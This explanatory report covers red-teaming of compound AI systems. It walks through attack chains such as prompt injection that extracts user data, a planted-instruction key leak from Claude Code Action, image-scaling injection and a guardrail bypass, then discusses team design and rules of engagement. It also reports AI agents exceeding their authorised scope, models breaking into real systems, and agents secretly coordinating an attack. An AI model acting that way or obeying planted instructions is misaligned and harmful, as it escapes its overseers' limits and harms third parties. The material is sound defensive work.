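In its 2020 exercise, Microsoft tried to disrupt an Azure service and fooled its own model for approving cloud resources. Azure's red team and its Trustworthy ML team ran the exercise together, according to *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the ATLAS case studies. The current entry in MITRE ATLAS lists eight steps, which the table combines into five.

| Step | Skill | Evidence gained | What one specialist would have reported | Control |
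|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the target and log in with a valid account | Penetration testing | Access to the internal network | A stolen password would let an outsider in | A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone |
| Find and copy the model file and training data | Penetration testing | White-box access to the model | An ordinary account can read files it doesn't need | Access only for approved identities |
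| Search for harmful inputs offline | Adversarial machine learning | Inputs that the copy handles badly | The model has weaknesses, if an attacker can get a copy | None, because this happens on the attacker's computer |
| Test the inputs through an exposed interface | Both | Proof that they work on the live service | The interface accepts unusual requests | Limits on repeated tests |
| Replay the inputs | Both | A disrupted service | The service fails under certain requests | A check on the model's decisions |

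A penetration tester could have rated the readable files as a minor finding, since reading them disrupts nothing. A machine-learning specialist could have found the harmful inputs if given the model, but the service's owner might have objected that no attacker would have it. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the exercise under software vulnerability, information leak and adversarial example.

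Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* covers a talk in which Microsoft's Hyrum Anderson described what appears to be the same exercise. The model chose which physical machine would run each program that users requested. The team found requests that made the model put too much work on one machine. They then sent those requests from a different account, with programs that used so much processor time and memory that too little was left for everyone else's programs.

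Accounts differ on how the team got its copy of the model. ATLAS records a stolen model file, Anderson described a rough copy built from training data that anyone could view, and CyberDefenders' guide describes repeated queries. If ATLAS or Anderson is right, limiting queries would have done little to stop the attack, because the team searched offline. Anderson said the team chose to work offline because they didn't know what logging the live service had.

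ATLAS recommends restricting models and training data to approved identities, so that a stolen account exposes less. Anderson also recommended a sanity check to keep the model from overcommitting a machine. That check is probably the best place to break this chain, because it works however the attacker found the requests.

### Tesla's driver assistance, 2019

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Model S running software from 2018. The researchers started with full control of the Autopilot computer, gained remotely through flaws in its software. A penetration tester who stopped there would have reported a compromised computer without knowing what an attacker could do to the car through it.

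To find out, the team reverse engineered the computer's firmware (its built-in software), which Tesla had not encrypted. They found the program that sent steering commands and learned that each command carried a timestamp and a counter, which made commands difficult to forge. So they altered the program itself to put their own steering angles into otherwise genuine commands.

They could then steer the car with a wireless gamepad. This worked without limits when the car was parked and at high speed in adaptive cruise control. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main flaw with updates in 2017 and 2018, before it received the report. Fixing that flaw breaks the chain at its first step. Stronger checks on the commands would probably not have helped, because the commands came from the program that was supposed to send them.

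The team also attacked the neural network that recognized lanes. They first tried to hide a real lane from it, but this took patches that a driver would probably notice. They concluded that the network was good at recognizing damaged or partly hidden lanes, and wondered whether it might also recognize lanes that weren't there. A few small stickers at an intersection were enough to lead the car into the oncoming lane while it was steering itself.

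The sticker attack didn't require access to the victim's car, so it is a separate route to the same harm. Access to a car helped the researchers develop the attack, because they could replace camera images inside the car's software and read the network's output. An attacker could develop the stickers on their own car and then use them against other people's. An assessor who listed control of the victim's computer as a requirement would have underestimated the danger.

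A machine-learning specialist with access only to the neural network could have reported that it mistook false lanes for real ones, but not whether the car would follow them. The road test showed that the car would, and the researchers concluded that steering relied on the cameras alone. They suggested that the car ignore a lane that leads into oncoming traffic. In its reply, published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily take over. Driver takeover is a real safeguard, but it depends on the driver noticing in time.

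### Microsoft's three-step operation

Bullwinkel and colleagues briefly describe an operation in which Microsoft's testers, writing all the prompts by hand, got private user data out of a generative AI product.

The testers first identified some of the product's internal Python functions, using prompt injections written in a natural language with little training data. This probably worked because developers have fewer examples in such languages for teaching a model what to refuse. A tester who stopped there would have reported only that the product reveals details of its design, a flaw that a busy developer could easily put off fixing.

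Next, the testers used indirect prompt injection to get the model to write a script that called those functions. This step alone shows that the model can write unwanted code, which does nothing until something runs it. Finally, the testers ran the script, and it extracted the data. This last step needed conventional security skills because someone had to understand what the functions could access.

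A code reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with functions like these if the company's own software could call them safely. To spot the flaw, the reviewer would have had to know that a stranger could influence a script that called them. The most reliable fix is probably to run such scripts in an isolated environment that has no network connection and holds only the current user's data. Hiding the function names would only slow an attacker down.

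A newer MITRE ATLAS entry with a similar structure concerns Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's Claude model on the issues and comments in a GitHub project. Researchers studied its code and found that it isolated Claude's system commands from stored credentials, but not the built-in file-reading tool. They then planted instructions in GitHub content. In their test setup, Claude used the file-reading tool to get a secret key and wrote it out in a form that GitHub's scanner for leaked keys didn't recognize.

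Working alone, a code reviewer might have reported an inconsistency between two tools, and a prompt tester might have kept trying the isolated commands and concluded that the key was safe.

### An image that changes when it shrinks

Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to a model. The simplest method divides the image into blocks and keeps one pixel from each, so in a block of 16 pixels, the other 15 have no effect on the small image. An attacker who knows which pixels the method keeps can alter them to write a message that is hard to see at full size. More complex methods combine several pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on the pixels with the most weight.

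Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how researchers used image scaling for prompt injection. They mainly demonstrated the attack on the Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for using Google's Gemini models. They had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, with a default configuration that approved every tool call.

| Step | Skill | Evidence gained | What one specialist would have reported | Control |
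|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send test patterns and study how they shrink | Reverse engineering | The product's scaling method | The product uses a standard method | No shrinking, with a limit on upload size |
| Make an image whose small version contains instructions | Adversarial machine learning | Text that the model can read and the user can't | The model follows instructions in images | A preview of the small image |
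| Have the user upload it | Penetration testing | Calendar data, emailed to the attacker | Tool calls run without confirmation | Confirmation before sensitive tool calls |

Together, the three findings let a stranger read someone's Google Calendar after that person uploaded what looked like an ordinary picture. Reported separately, none would have sounded very alarming. The scaling method is public knowledge, and the approval setting saves the user some clicks.

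Trail of Bits advises against trying to pick the safest scaling method, because the attack isn't limited to the three most common ones. A preview helps only if it shows what the model receives. Google's Vertex AI Studio, which was also vulnerable, displayed the full-size image, so a careful user would have seen nothing wrong.

Confirmation is the strongest of these controls because it also works against instructions that arrive by other routes. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the summary of a later talk, extends the idea to audio and other kinds of preprocessing, so a company that only repaired its image scaling could face the same problem with voice messages.

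### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a supplier wants the retailer's assistant to issue undeserved refunds. The supplier's planted text has to reach the model, the model has to obey it, and the refund tool has to pay without checking. If these steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 1.0, the chance that one pass through the chain succeeds is:

0.9 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.27

*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) also treats an attack path as a system that fails if any step fails. A chain can therefore never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, which here has a 30% chance. The chain is more serious than its individual steps because together they can do more harm. A planted sentence costs the retailer nothing if the model ignores it, and a model that follows it can't lose much money without a refund tool.

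Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The second probability must be the chance that the model obeys the planted text *given that the text reached it in the attack*. Testers often measure the steps separately, for example by pasting the planted text directly into the model's input. Multiplying those results assumes that the steps are independent.

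Suppose the testers try 100 customer questions. The planted text reaches the model for 90 of them, and in a separate test the model obeys the text for 30. Multiplying the two rates gives 27%, which is right if 27 of those 30 questions are among the 90. But all 30 could be among the 90, which would make the true rate 30%. Or the 30 could include all ten questions for which the text never reaches the model, which would make the true rate 20%.

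The error can be much larger. If two steps each work for half the questions, multiplying their success rates gives 25%, but the true rate for both together could be anything from zero to 50%. Testers can avoid this error by running the whole chain many times and counting the successes.

Researchers who model attacks on conventional networks also assume that the steps are independent. *FASHION* (2019) explains that this assumption is common because allowing for correlated steps makes the problem much harder. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) also assumes that attackers don't get better during an attack, which poorly describes someone who rewrites a prompt after every refusal. *BASCPS* (2020) lets the difficulty of a step depend on how the attacker reached it, but this makes the model much larger.

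Repeated passes through a chain may not be independent either. Ten independent passes at 27% would produce at least one success about 96% of the time. If the first step fails because a filter permanently blocks the supplier's page in 10% of cases, the chance falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 87%.

An attacker may have more than one way to complete a step. If the supplier has a second, independent way of misleading the model that also works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, and the whole chain succeeds about 46% of the time. Blocking one of the two methods reduces this to 27%, while a proper check in the refund tool reduces it to zero. The retailer should therefore look for a step that every route must pass through.

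### How a software flaw makes a model attack practical

Many attacks on models seem theoretical because they assume access that an outsider doesn't have. *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) argues that flaws in software and hardware can supply this access in compound AI systems, which combine several models with databases and other tools.

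Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an attack that spreads false information by adding documents to the database a model searches. The attacker needs permission to write to the database, which in a company only administrators may have. But a SQL injection flaw in the software around the model could let an outsider add documents anyway. They point to such a flaw in LangChain.

In the retailer example, suppose only staff can edit the returns policy, and an outsider has a 1% chance of getting text into it. With the other two steps unchanged, the chain succeeds 0.01 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3% of the time. If a bug in the supplier website then lets suppliers overwrite any document, the first probability rises to 0.9 and the chain's success rate rises to 27%, a 90-fold increase, even though the model is no easier to fool.

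This bug deserves a higher severity rating than a reviewer who looked only at the supplier website might give it, because the assistant uses the returns policy to decide who gets money. That reviewer might rate the bug as low, since the policy is public and the retailer can restore it from a backup.

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a crash helps the attacker. Some products rewrite each prompt before the main model receives it, which can spoil a jailbreak that depends on exact wording. Designers often let requests skip this step if the rewriting software fails, so that customers still get an answer. An attacker who can crash that software can then send the jailbreak unchanged. Most reviewers would report the crash as an availability problem. If the product refused requests when the rewriting software failed, the crash would cause an outage but wouldn't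 help with the jailbreak.

The full chain also gets past a guardrail, a separate model that blocks harmful requests, by corrupting the guardrail's copy of the prompt in memory. The main model has its own copy and still receives the original. The attacker has to run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail, which a customer with only chat access can't do.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that this chain succeeds between 57% and 77% of the time, depending on the method. They multiplied the success rates of the separate steps, taking the rate for the memory fault from other researchers' experiments. But the steps may not be independent. In two of the three methods, prompts with several harmful words were harder to get past the guardrail, and they might also be harder to use in a jailbreak. The figures are therefore rough estimates. The case for chains that rely on hardware faults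 is weaker than the case for the database attack, which needs only an ordinary software bug.

An attack can also move in the other direction, from the model to the software. The LangChain flaw in *Cascade* lets an attacker carry out SQL injection through a crafted prompt. This works even if the database accepts no connections from outside, because the model is already connected to it and anyone can send the model a message. A penetration tester who checked only for outside connections might have considered the database safe.

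## How assessment teams divide the work

An organization can assign each phase of an assessment to a different specialist team, put the specialists on one mixed team, or keep a small core team that calls in experts. If separate specialists never talk to each other, they may report the retailer's overwritable returns policy and its easily misled assistant as two minor findings instead of one serious one. Most of the published evidence on these arrangements comes from the teams that use them.

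### NVIDIA's four phases

NVIDIA divides an assessment into four phases and suggests which existing teams could handle each one. The last column applies the phases to the retailer.

| Phase | What it covers | Team likely to have the skills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learning what the target consists of and how to reach it | Offensive security | Finding a server that a developer forgot |
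| Technical vulnerabilities | Conventional security flaws | Offensive security | The refund tool doesn't check who owns an order |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, poisoning and leaks of training data | Machine-learning researchers | An altered photograph gets an intact kettle classified as broken |
| Harm and abuse | Misuse, bias and models that don't suit their setting | Responsible AI | The assistant helps someone write scam messages |

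A company can start this way with its existing staff, and each team can work to its own standards. NVIDIA keeps all four phases in one framework, so the results contribute to a single assessment no matter who does the testing.

NVIDIA's own AI red team, though, combines offensive security professionals and data scientists. NVIDIA prefers to have the necessary skills on the same team or adjacent ones. It calls the gains in learning and effectiveness "undeniable", and reports that its conventional red teamers now contribute to academic papers while its data scientists get credit for entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. This is decent evidence that the two groups learned each other's skills, but it doesn't show that they found more flaws than two separate teams would have.

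NVIDIA's example of a prompt injection makes a better case for combined teams. Some developers pass a language model's output to Python's `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. A machine-learning researcher testing the model alone would see it produce odd text. A conventional tester would recognize the dangerous function, but might assume that its input could come only from the company's own software. The finding belongs to both phases, and so does the fix, because checking the text before running it limits what a successful injection can do.

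NVIDIA also suggests tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. In one, somebody is scanning the internal network from a server that runs a language model. This looks like a conventional break-in, but the intruder may have got onto the server through a prompt. According to NVIDIA, most of its scenarios span several areas in this way.

### Google's combination of teams

Google already had a conventional red team when it created one for AI. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) describes the AI team as closely aligned with the conventional one but with enough AI expertise to carry out complex technical attacks. It learns what real attackers are doing from Google's threat intelligence groups and gets new attacks from research at Google DeepMind. It also adapts laboratory attacks to work against real products.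 Some attacks fail outside the laboratory, while others that look harmless on an isolated model become catastrophic in a product that holds sensitive data.

Many attacks on models also need access that only a conventional intruder would have. To copy a competitor's model, for example, an attacker might send a phishing email to one engineer and then move through the network to the computer of a second engineer who can open the model's files. Fabian and Crisp conclude that a conventional red team is a good starting point, but that attacks on AI quickly become complex enough to need specialists.

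Assessment teams leave part of the testing to the engineers who build each product. These engineers try individual attacks on individual parts, such as prompts that might produce an unwanted answer, which Google calls adversarial testing. The red team plays a particular attacker pursuing a particular goal from beginning to end. The retailer could copy this division by having its developers run known attack prompts before every release, instead of paying expensive testers to do it.

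*AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues from Google and DeepMind, lists three ingredients of a machine-learning red team: expertise in machine learning, an attacker's mindset, and machine learning deployed in production. The slides also match teams to targets. For a service that offers access to a model, a conventional red team may be enough. During model development, the conventional team attacks the infrastructure and supply chain, the machine-learning red team joins in research to anticipate new threats, and the model undergoes adversarial testing. A product with built-in machine learning needs all three kinds of work.

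By that rule, the support assistant needs the full combination, even though the retailer rents its model and trains no large model itself. The rule is plausible because the assistant issues refunds in response to text, but the slides include no results to support it.

### Microsoft's core team and its outside experts

Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 products, only identifies risks. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the product teams have the resources to develop the repairs. This division helps because product engineers know their own code and testers don't end up judging repairs they designed. The disadvantage is that product teams can delay acting on a finding while they work on new features.

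Someone also has to test the repair, because it can introduce a new problem. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of red teaming and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. They suggest that purple teaming, which applies attack and defense continually, may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of testing does.

The core team calls in outside help when it can't judge a result itself. Language models are reasonably good at recognizing hate speech, for example, but less reliable at grading answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so Microsoft has relied on subject experts in several operations. The retailer might ask someone from the refund desk who knows what a suspicious claim looks like. That person may never have heard of prompt injection but can still tell the testers that a certain kind of refund would set off an alarm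 within an hour.

Microsoft made its use of outsiders more formal in July 2026, when *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Through EXTRA, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its operations when the work requires knowledge of a particular language, region or kind of attack.

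Only the second part, the network of specialists, adds testers to the team. The university gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't have to test anything for Microsoft. The gift to a research group at NYU (2026) was $25,000, enough to pay a researcher for only a short time. Microsoft didn't say in its announcement how many specialists have joined the network or what they have found.

Microsoft spends far more on bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for individual findings. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that 562 researchers shared more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or about $8,000 per report. The company pays only for results but has little control over where researchers look.

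A core team that calls in outside experts is probably the most realistic arrangement for a company the size of the retailer, which might commission one assessment a year. Its weakness is that the core team has to recognize when it needs an expert. A penetration tester who has never heard of tracing, a conversion step that changed the behavior of YOLOv7 models, would have no reason to ask a machine-learning specialist about a converted model. So even a small core team should include someone from security and someone from machine learning.

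### Four people and four weeks

Suppose the retailer hires four people for four weeks: a code reviewer who also does reverse engineering, a penetration tester, a machine-learning specialist and a data scientist. That is 16 person-weeks, compared with nine for the ExecuTorch review, but the code reviewer has only four of them. The reviewer therefore looks only at the code that handles refunds, document uploads and photographs.

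Suppose also that the retailer uses another company's image model to check photos for damage. The supplier won't share the source code but has agreed to let the team reverse engineer the program.

| Week | Code reviewer | Penetration tester | Machine-learning specialist | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the refund and upload code; takes apart the photo checker | Maps accounts and services; checks that the test system is isolated | Tries simple attacks by hand | Agrees with refund staff on what counts as success; records normal behavior |
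| 2 | Passes on code flaws and the photo checker's design | Exploits the flaws | Builds a substitute photo checker; writes text to plant | Automates the trials; checks a sample of grades by hand |
| 3 | Searches for variants of confirmed flaws | Runs complete attack chains with the machine-learning specialist | Adapts attacks that fail | Measures the best candidates |
| 4 | Reads the repaired code | Repeats the exploits | Tries to get around the repairs | Repeats the measurements |

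The team spends the first day or two writing a threat model together. The one-page document describes two attackers who want refunds they aren't owed: a dishonest customer with an ordinary account and a supplier who can edit product pages. Without it, the machine-learning specialist could easily waste a week on an attack that requires the rented model's weights, which neither attacker has.

By the start of the second week, the reviewer has learned that the photo checker shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and recognized the general design of its network. The machine-learning specialist can now build a substitute. She submits 2,000 photographs to the real checker and trains a similar network to reproduce its scores. With the substitute, she has gradients and can search for attacks as fast as her computer allows, and she only needs to try the best few on the real checker. If she had guessed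 the wrong picture size, much of the fine detail in her altered photographs might have disappeared when the checker shrank them.

The reviewer has also found a flaw in the upload page, which checks that a supplier has logged in but doesn't check which document the supplier is replacing. He gives the penetration tester the line of code, a request that reaches it and the kind of account the request needs. Within an afternoon she has replaced the returns policy on the test system. Working from outside, she might have needed days to guess this was possible.

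Her result changes the machine-learning specialist's work. Until now, the specialist has been writing text for product pages, where the assistant is supposed to ignore instructions. The assistant is supposed to follow the returns policy, so text planted there can state a new rule, such as "Refund orders under $200 without a return." A team that tested the model in a separate phase might have finished before anyone discovered this.

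In the third week, the specialist gives the data scientist her three most promising attacks and notes that she tried 40. For each one he needs the exact text, the starting state of the system and the agreed sign of success. He runs each attack 200 times through the whole system and counts refunds in the payment log. At two minutes per trial, the 600 trials take 20 hours, so he can leave them running overnight. He returns the transcripts of failed attempts to the specialist, who uses them to adapt the attacks. Each adapted attack needs new trials, so the team should set a deadline for submitting them.

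The fourth week is the most fragile part of this plan because it depends on the retailer's developers repairing the main flaws in a few days. They can add a check to the upload page that quickly, but a new photo checker would have to come from the supplier. The contract should therefore include a day or two of later testing. The plan also depends heavily on the reviewer. If he is ill in the first week, two of his colleagues will start the second week with much less to work on.

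### What falls between the roles

Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that testers who understand only infrastructure may miss ways to influence a model's behavior, while those who understand only models may miss conventional ways into the system. They also list identity management, data governance, human factors and knowledge of the field in which the system operates as useful skills, and four people can't cover all of these areas.

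In the retailer's plan, the step most likely to go untested is the clerk's approval of large refunds. The penetration tester may assume the approval already works as a safeguard, and the machine-learning specialist may test only the assistant's output, so nobody tests whether a misleading summary would persuade the clerk to approve a refund. Work could also be missed if the model's supplier releases a new version in the third week, because somebody has to notice and decide which measurements to repeat. The team can deal with both problems by listing such tasks in the first week and assigning each to one person.

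Companies have had similar gaps in their everyday work. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people who built or supplied data for machine-learning models. Almost none had tested their models against adversarial attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for them afterwards. It was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model. Machine-learning teams had little contact with security teams or with other teams working on the same pipeline.

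The interviews are several years old, and the interviewees, recruited through a freelancing site, may see less of a client's security arrangements than permanent staff do. But if a company has never decided who defends its model, an assessment team won't know whom to give its findings to. This is a particular problem under Microsoft's rule that testers don't make repairs.

A newer survey offers weak evidence that the two professions also differ in how much they worry about attacks on models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. But the survey had only 12 participants, and ten of them had worked in machine learning, which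 leaves two people for comparison. The result for education in machine learning also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056, against 0.05).

Dividing the work too finely can create gaps. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. At one social media company, each of four team members monitored a different list of keywords. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the assigned words and had no broader goal, so all four could easily have missed a harmful comment that used none of those words.

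Ren and colleagues also heard about pressure from managers. Eleven participants said testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when serious flaws are most expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. A team in such a position may be unable to get an unwelcome finding fixed, even if it divides its work well.

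One of these participants said that testers who work closely with developers, and so know how they trained a model, tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. This is a reasonable argument for occasionally bringing in outsiders, even when a company has a good mixed team. The study mostly concerns harmful content rather than break-ins, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of experience, so conditions may be better in established security teams.

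Researchers can rarely watch such teams at work. Red teaming in industry often takes place in confidential settings, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based on 22 interviews. To keep participants from remembering their work as tidier than it was, the interviewers asked them about datasets and articles they had published. This was sensible, but it favors the kind of work that people publish.

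Interviews like these can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is or whether a mixed team finds more than separate teams with the same budget. The main argument for mixed teams is that some attacks require several kinds of knowledge at once, and many such attacks have been documented.

### Rules of engagement

Before the first week, the retailer and the testers need to agree in writing on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack, how, and when they must stop. A conventional agreement lists computers, applications and accounts. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that it also list the behaviors testers may challenge and the means they may use, such as planting prompts, changing documents that the model retrieves, creating fake support tickets or poisoning test data. If the agreement leaves these out, the testers may have to limit themselves to the infrastructure.

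For the support assistant, the agreement might include these rules:

- The testers attack a full copy of the assistant, which has invented customers and uses the payment provider's test service. They plant nothing on live product pages, because the real assistant could read it while helping a real customer.
- They may change any document that a supplier account can reach, and may trigger any refund in the test system.
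- The suppliers of the rented model and the photo checker have agreed to the tests in writing.
- If a tester sees a real customer's record, or any traffic leaves the test network, everyone stops and calls a named person at the retailer.
- The testers keep a list of every account, document and memory entry they create, and remove them all at the end.

The copy has to match the live system wherever a difference could change the test results. If the real refund tool has a $500 limit and the copy doesn't, an impressive test result may be impossible to reproduce on the live system. The last rule includes memory entries because any left behind could keep influencing refunds.

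### AI agents as testers

The four testers would almost certainly use AI themselves. Language models can draft fuzzing programs, as one did for the ExecuTorch review, and agents can operate a decompiler. AI-driven reports to Microsoft's bounty program increased sharply in the first half of 2026, according to eSecurity Planet. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. Of these, 159 had used language models in their tests during the previous year, mostly through general coding agents such as Claude Code.

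Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better than most existing evidence on how testers work. They recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI agent, Claude Code running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, with only its outer part reachable from outside. The researchers also let the same agent attack the network once on its own. Experts checked every finding and scored its severity from 1 to 8.

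| Result | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Severity score | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Made findings on the internal network | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Went outside the agreed scope | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

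The agent working alone beat the average person in both groups on findings and score, but it kept working on one outer web application and never reached the internal network. One participant's agent got stuck on the same application until he told it to try a different one, which led to the internal network. People added most by deciding where to go next. The experiment used only one model and gave it only one run alone, and a stronger model might well make these decisions without help.

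The agents also tended to take the same approach. Of the 13 AI-assisted people who got inside, 12 entered through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, which no AI-assisted participant managed to do. The group without AI made 16 findings that the other group missed, 11 of them high or critical in severity, and someone without AI had the highest individual score. If the retailer can afford it, the penetration tester should therefore work for some time without the agent, preferably before seeing its results.

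AI also made more work for whoever checked the reports. The AI-assisted group submitted 411 candidate findings, and the other group submitted 139. The experts rejected about a quarter of the AI-assisted group's findings and roughly a fifth of the other group's, so the error rate was only slightly higher with AI, but there was nearly three times as much to read. One report attributed stolen passwords to the wrong computer. Another described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. In the retailer's plan, the data scientist and the reviewer would need to set aside time in the third week to check the reports.

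### Keeping an agent within scope

The out-of-scope actions are the most worrying result. Four people took 87% of the out-of-scope actions in the AI-assisted group, but even without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 AI-assisted people went outside the scope, compared with two of the other 16.

All the AI-assisted participants gave their agents the authorized scope at the start. In one run, the agent was checking two permitted networks when it discovered a third and tested that too. In another, the agent proposed an out-of-scope network as one of several options. The participant selected it, and the agent took this as permission and continued even after recognizing that the network wasn't on the original list. A third agent refused to test unauthorized networks, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run.

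In one survey, 43% of respondents who mostly gave an AI agent a whole goal to pursue listed straying beyond the scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems, compared with 6% of those who used AI only for local assistance. One explanation, from a tester in the survey, is that agents summarize their earlier work when a session gets long, and the summary can lose the limits. People also find it hard to supervise every step when a single instruction sets off a long series of commands. The survey relied on volunteers, nearly all in mainland China, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

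Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope with technical controls, such as a gateway that blocks connections to unauthorized addresses. They are surely right, because these controls limit what the agent can reach even if it ignores or misunderstands its instructions about what it may attack.

Isolation can also fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. A written scope would have helped little, because the models had false information about where they were. Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

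The retailer's penetration tester should therefore check the isolation before starting an agent. From the agent's machine, she can try to reach a public website, the live refund tool and another computer in the office. All three attempts should fail. The agent should also have only test accounts, so that it can't do much with a connection she overlooked.

A team that runs several agents should also isolate them from one another. During an OpenAI security test in July 2026, agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Even harmless communication between agents would make the data scientist's measurements unreliable, because 200 trials by agents that share what they have learned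 are not independent.

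## Whether AI red teaming should be a branch of security red teaming

A company that puts security and machine-learning specialists on one team still has to decide whose methods they follow, what counts as a finding and who should hear about it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should be a specialty within security red teaming. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, whose Software Engineering Institute runs the CERT Coordination Center. The center handles reports of software flaws and would probably receive more AI reports if this view were adopted.

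### The argument for merging

The argument begins with attackers, who take the easiest route to what they want, whether it goes through a model or ordinary software. A red team should imitate them. If the retailer's red team is only allowed to type prompts, it can't imitate a dishonest supplier who would use a broken upload page.

A red team also has to test the parts of a system together, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. A system with an insecure part can still be secure if other controls contain the damage.

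Security teams already have much of what AI red teams lack, including written rules of engagement, structured threat modeling, large tool collections such as Metasploit and Kali Linux, and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw warns the affected companies before publishing it. Sinha and colleagues expect that extending these practices and tools to AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting from scratch. They describe open-source AI red-teaming tools as mostly research code that is often poorly maintained, though this criticism is weaker now that garak and PyRIT get regular releases.

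The final premise, and the least convincing, is that security red teaming has absorbed new technology before, including the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Those technologies all ran on software that people had written, so a tester could usually trace a failure to a line of code or a bad setting. Sinha and colleagues accept that a model's failures are harder to predict and explain, but reply that security testers also deal with closed programs whose code they can't read.

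They would accept either security teams with added AI expertise or AI teams with added security expertise, so the word "branch" overstates how far security would take over AI red teaming. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want AI and security red teaming to converge. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), instead places AI red teaming within software testing and evaluation, and advises AI evaluators not to recreate methods that already exist.

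### What the published papers show

Sinha and colleagues rely on an earlier review, written by most of the same researchers, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing on scope beforehand, scanning the target, analyzing its vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software.

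The AI papers also had a narrow range of targets. According to Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the review, 93 of the 99 papers studied only attacks through direct prompts, and eight reported disclosing their findings. Adversa AI sells AI security testing, so it has a reason to emphasize the gaps.

This is good evidence that two groups of researchers work separately, but much weaker evidence about what professional teams do. Academics get credit for new attacks, so they have little reason to describe a contract or a network scan in a paper on a new jailbreak. Companies do that work but rarely publish it. Microsoft's red team had attacked AI models by 2020, so the absence of AI from the security papers doesn't mean that security teams never attack models.

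How researchers choose papers also affects the result. A search for AI red teaming will find papers in which someone attacks an AI component. To learn what teams do in practice, researchers would need a sample of confidential test reports or contracts, or permission to watch teams work.

The missing threat models are a problem even if the papers don't represent practice, because a reader who doesn't know what access an attacker needs can't tell whether an attack threatens the retailer. Sinha and colleagues also criticize jailbreak research that ignores easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search.

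### The case for separate institutions

Some researchers think AI flaws need their own reporting system. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard AI flaw report, legal protection for good-faith testers, bounties for flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected.

Their practical concern is that someone who finds a prompt that defeats several companies' models may tell only one of them, or nobody. A security department may reject the report because no one broke into anything, and the finder may have violated the terms of service by testing. Sinha and colleagues describe a case that supports this concern, although they use it to argue for better coordination in general. Researchers told OpenAI how to extract training data from its model, and OpenAI patched the flaw. Google later released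 models with the same vulnerability.

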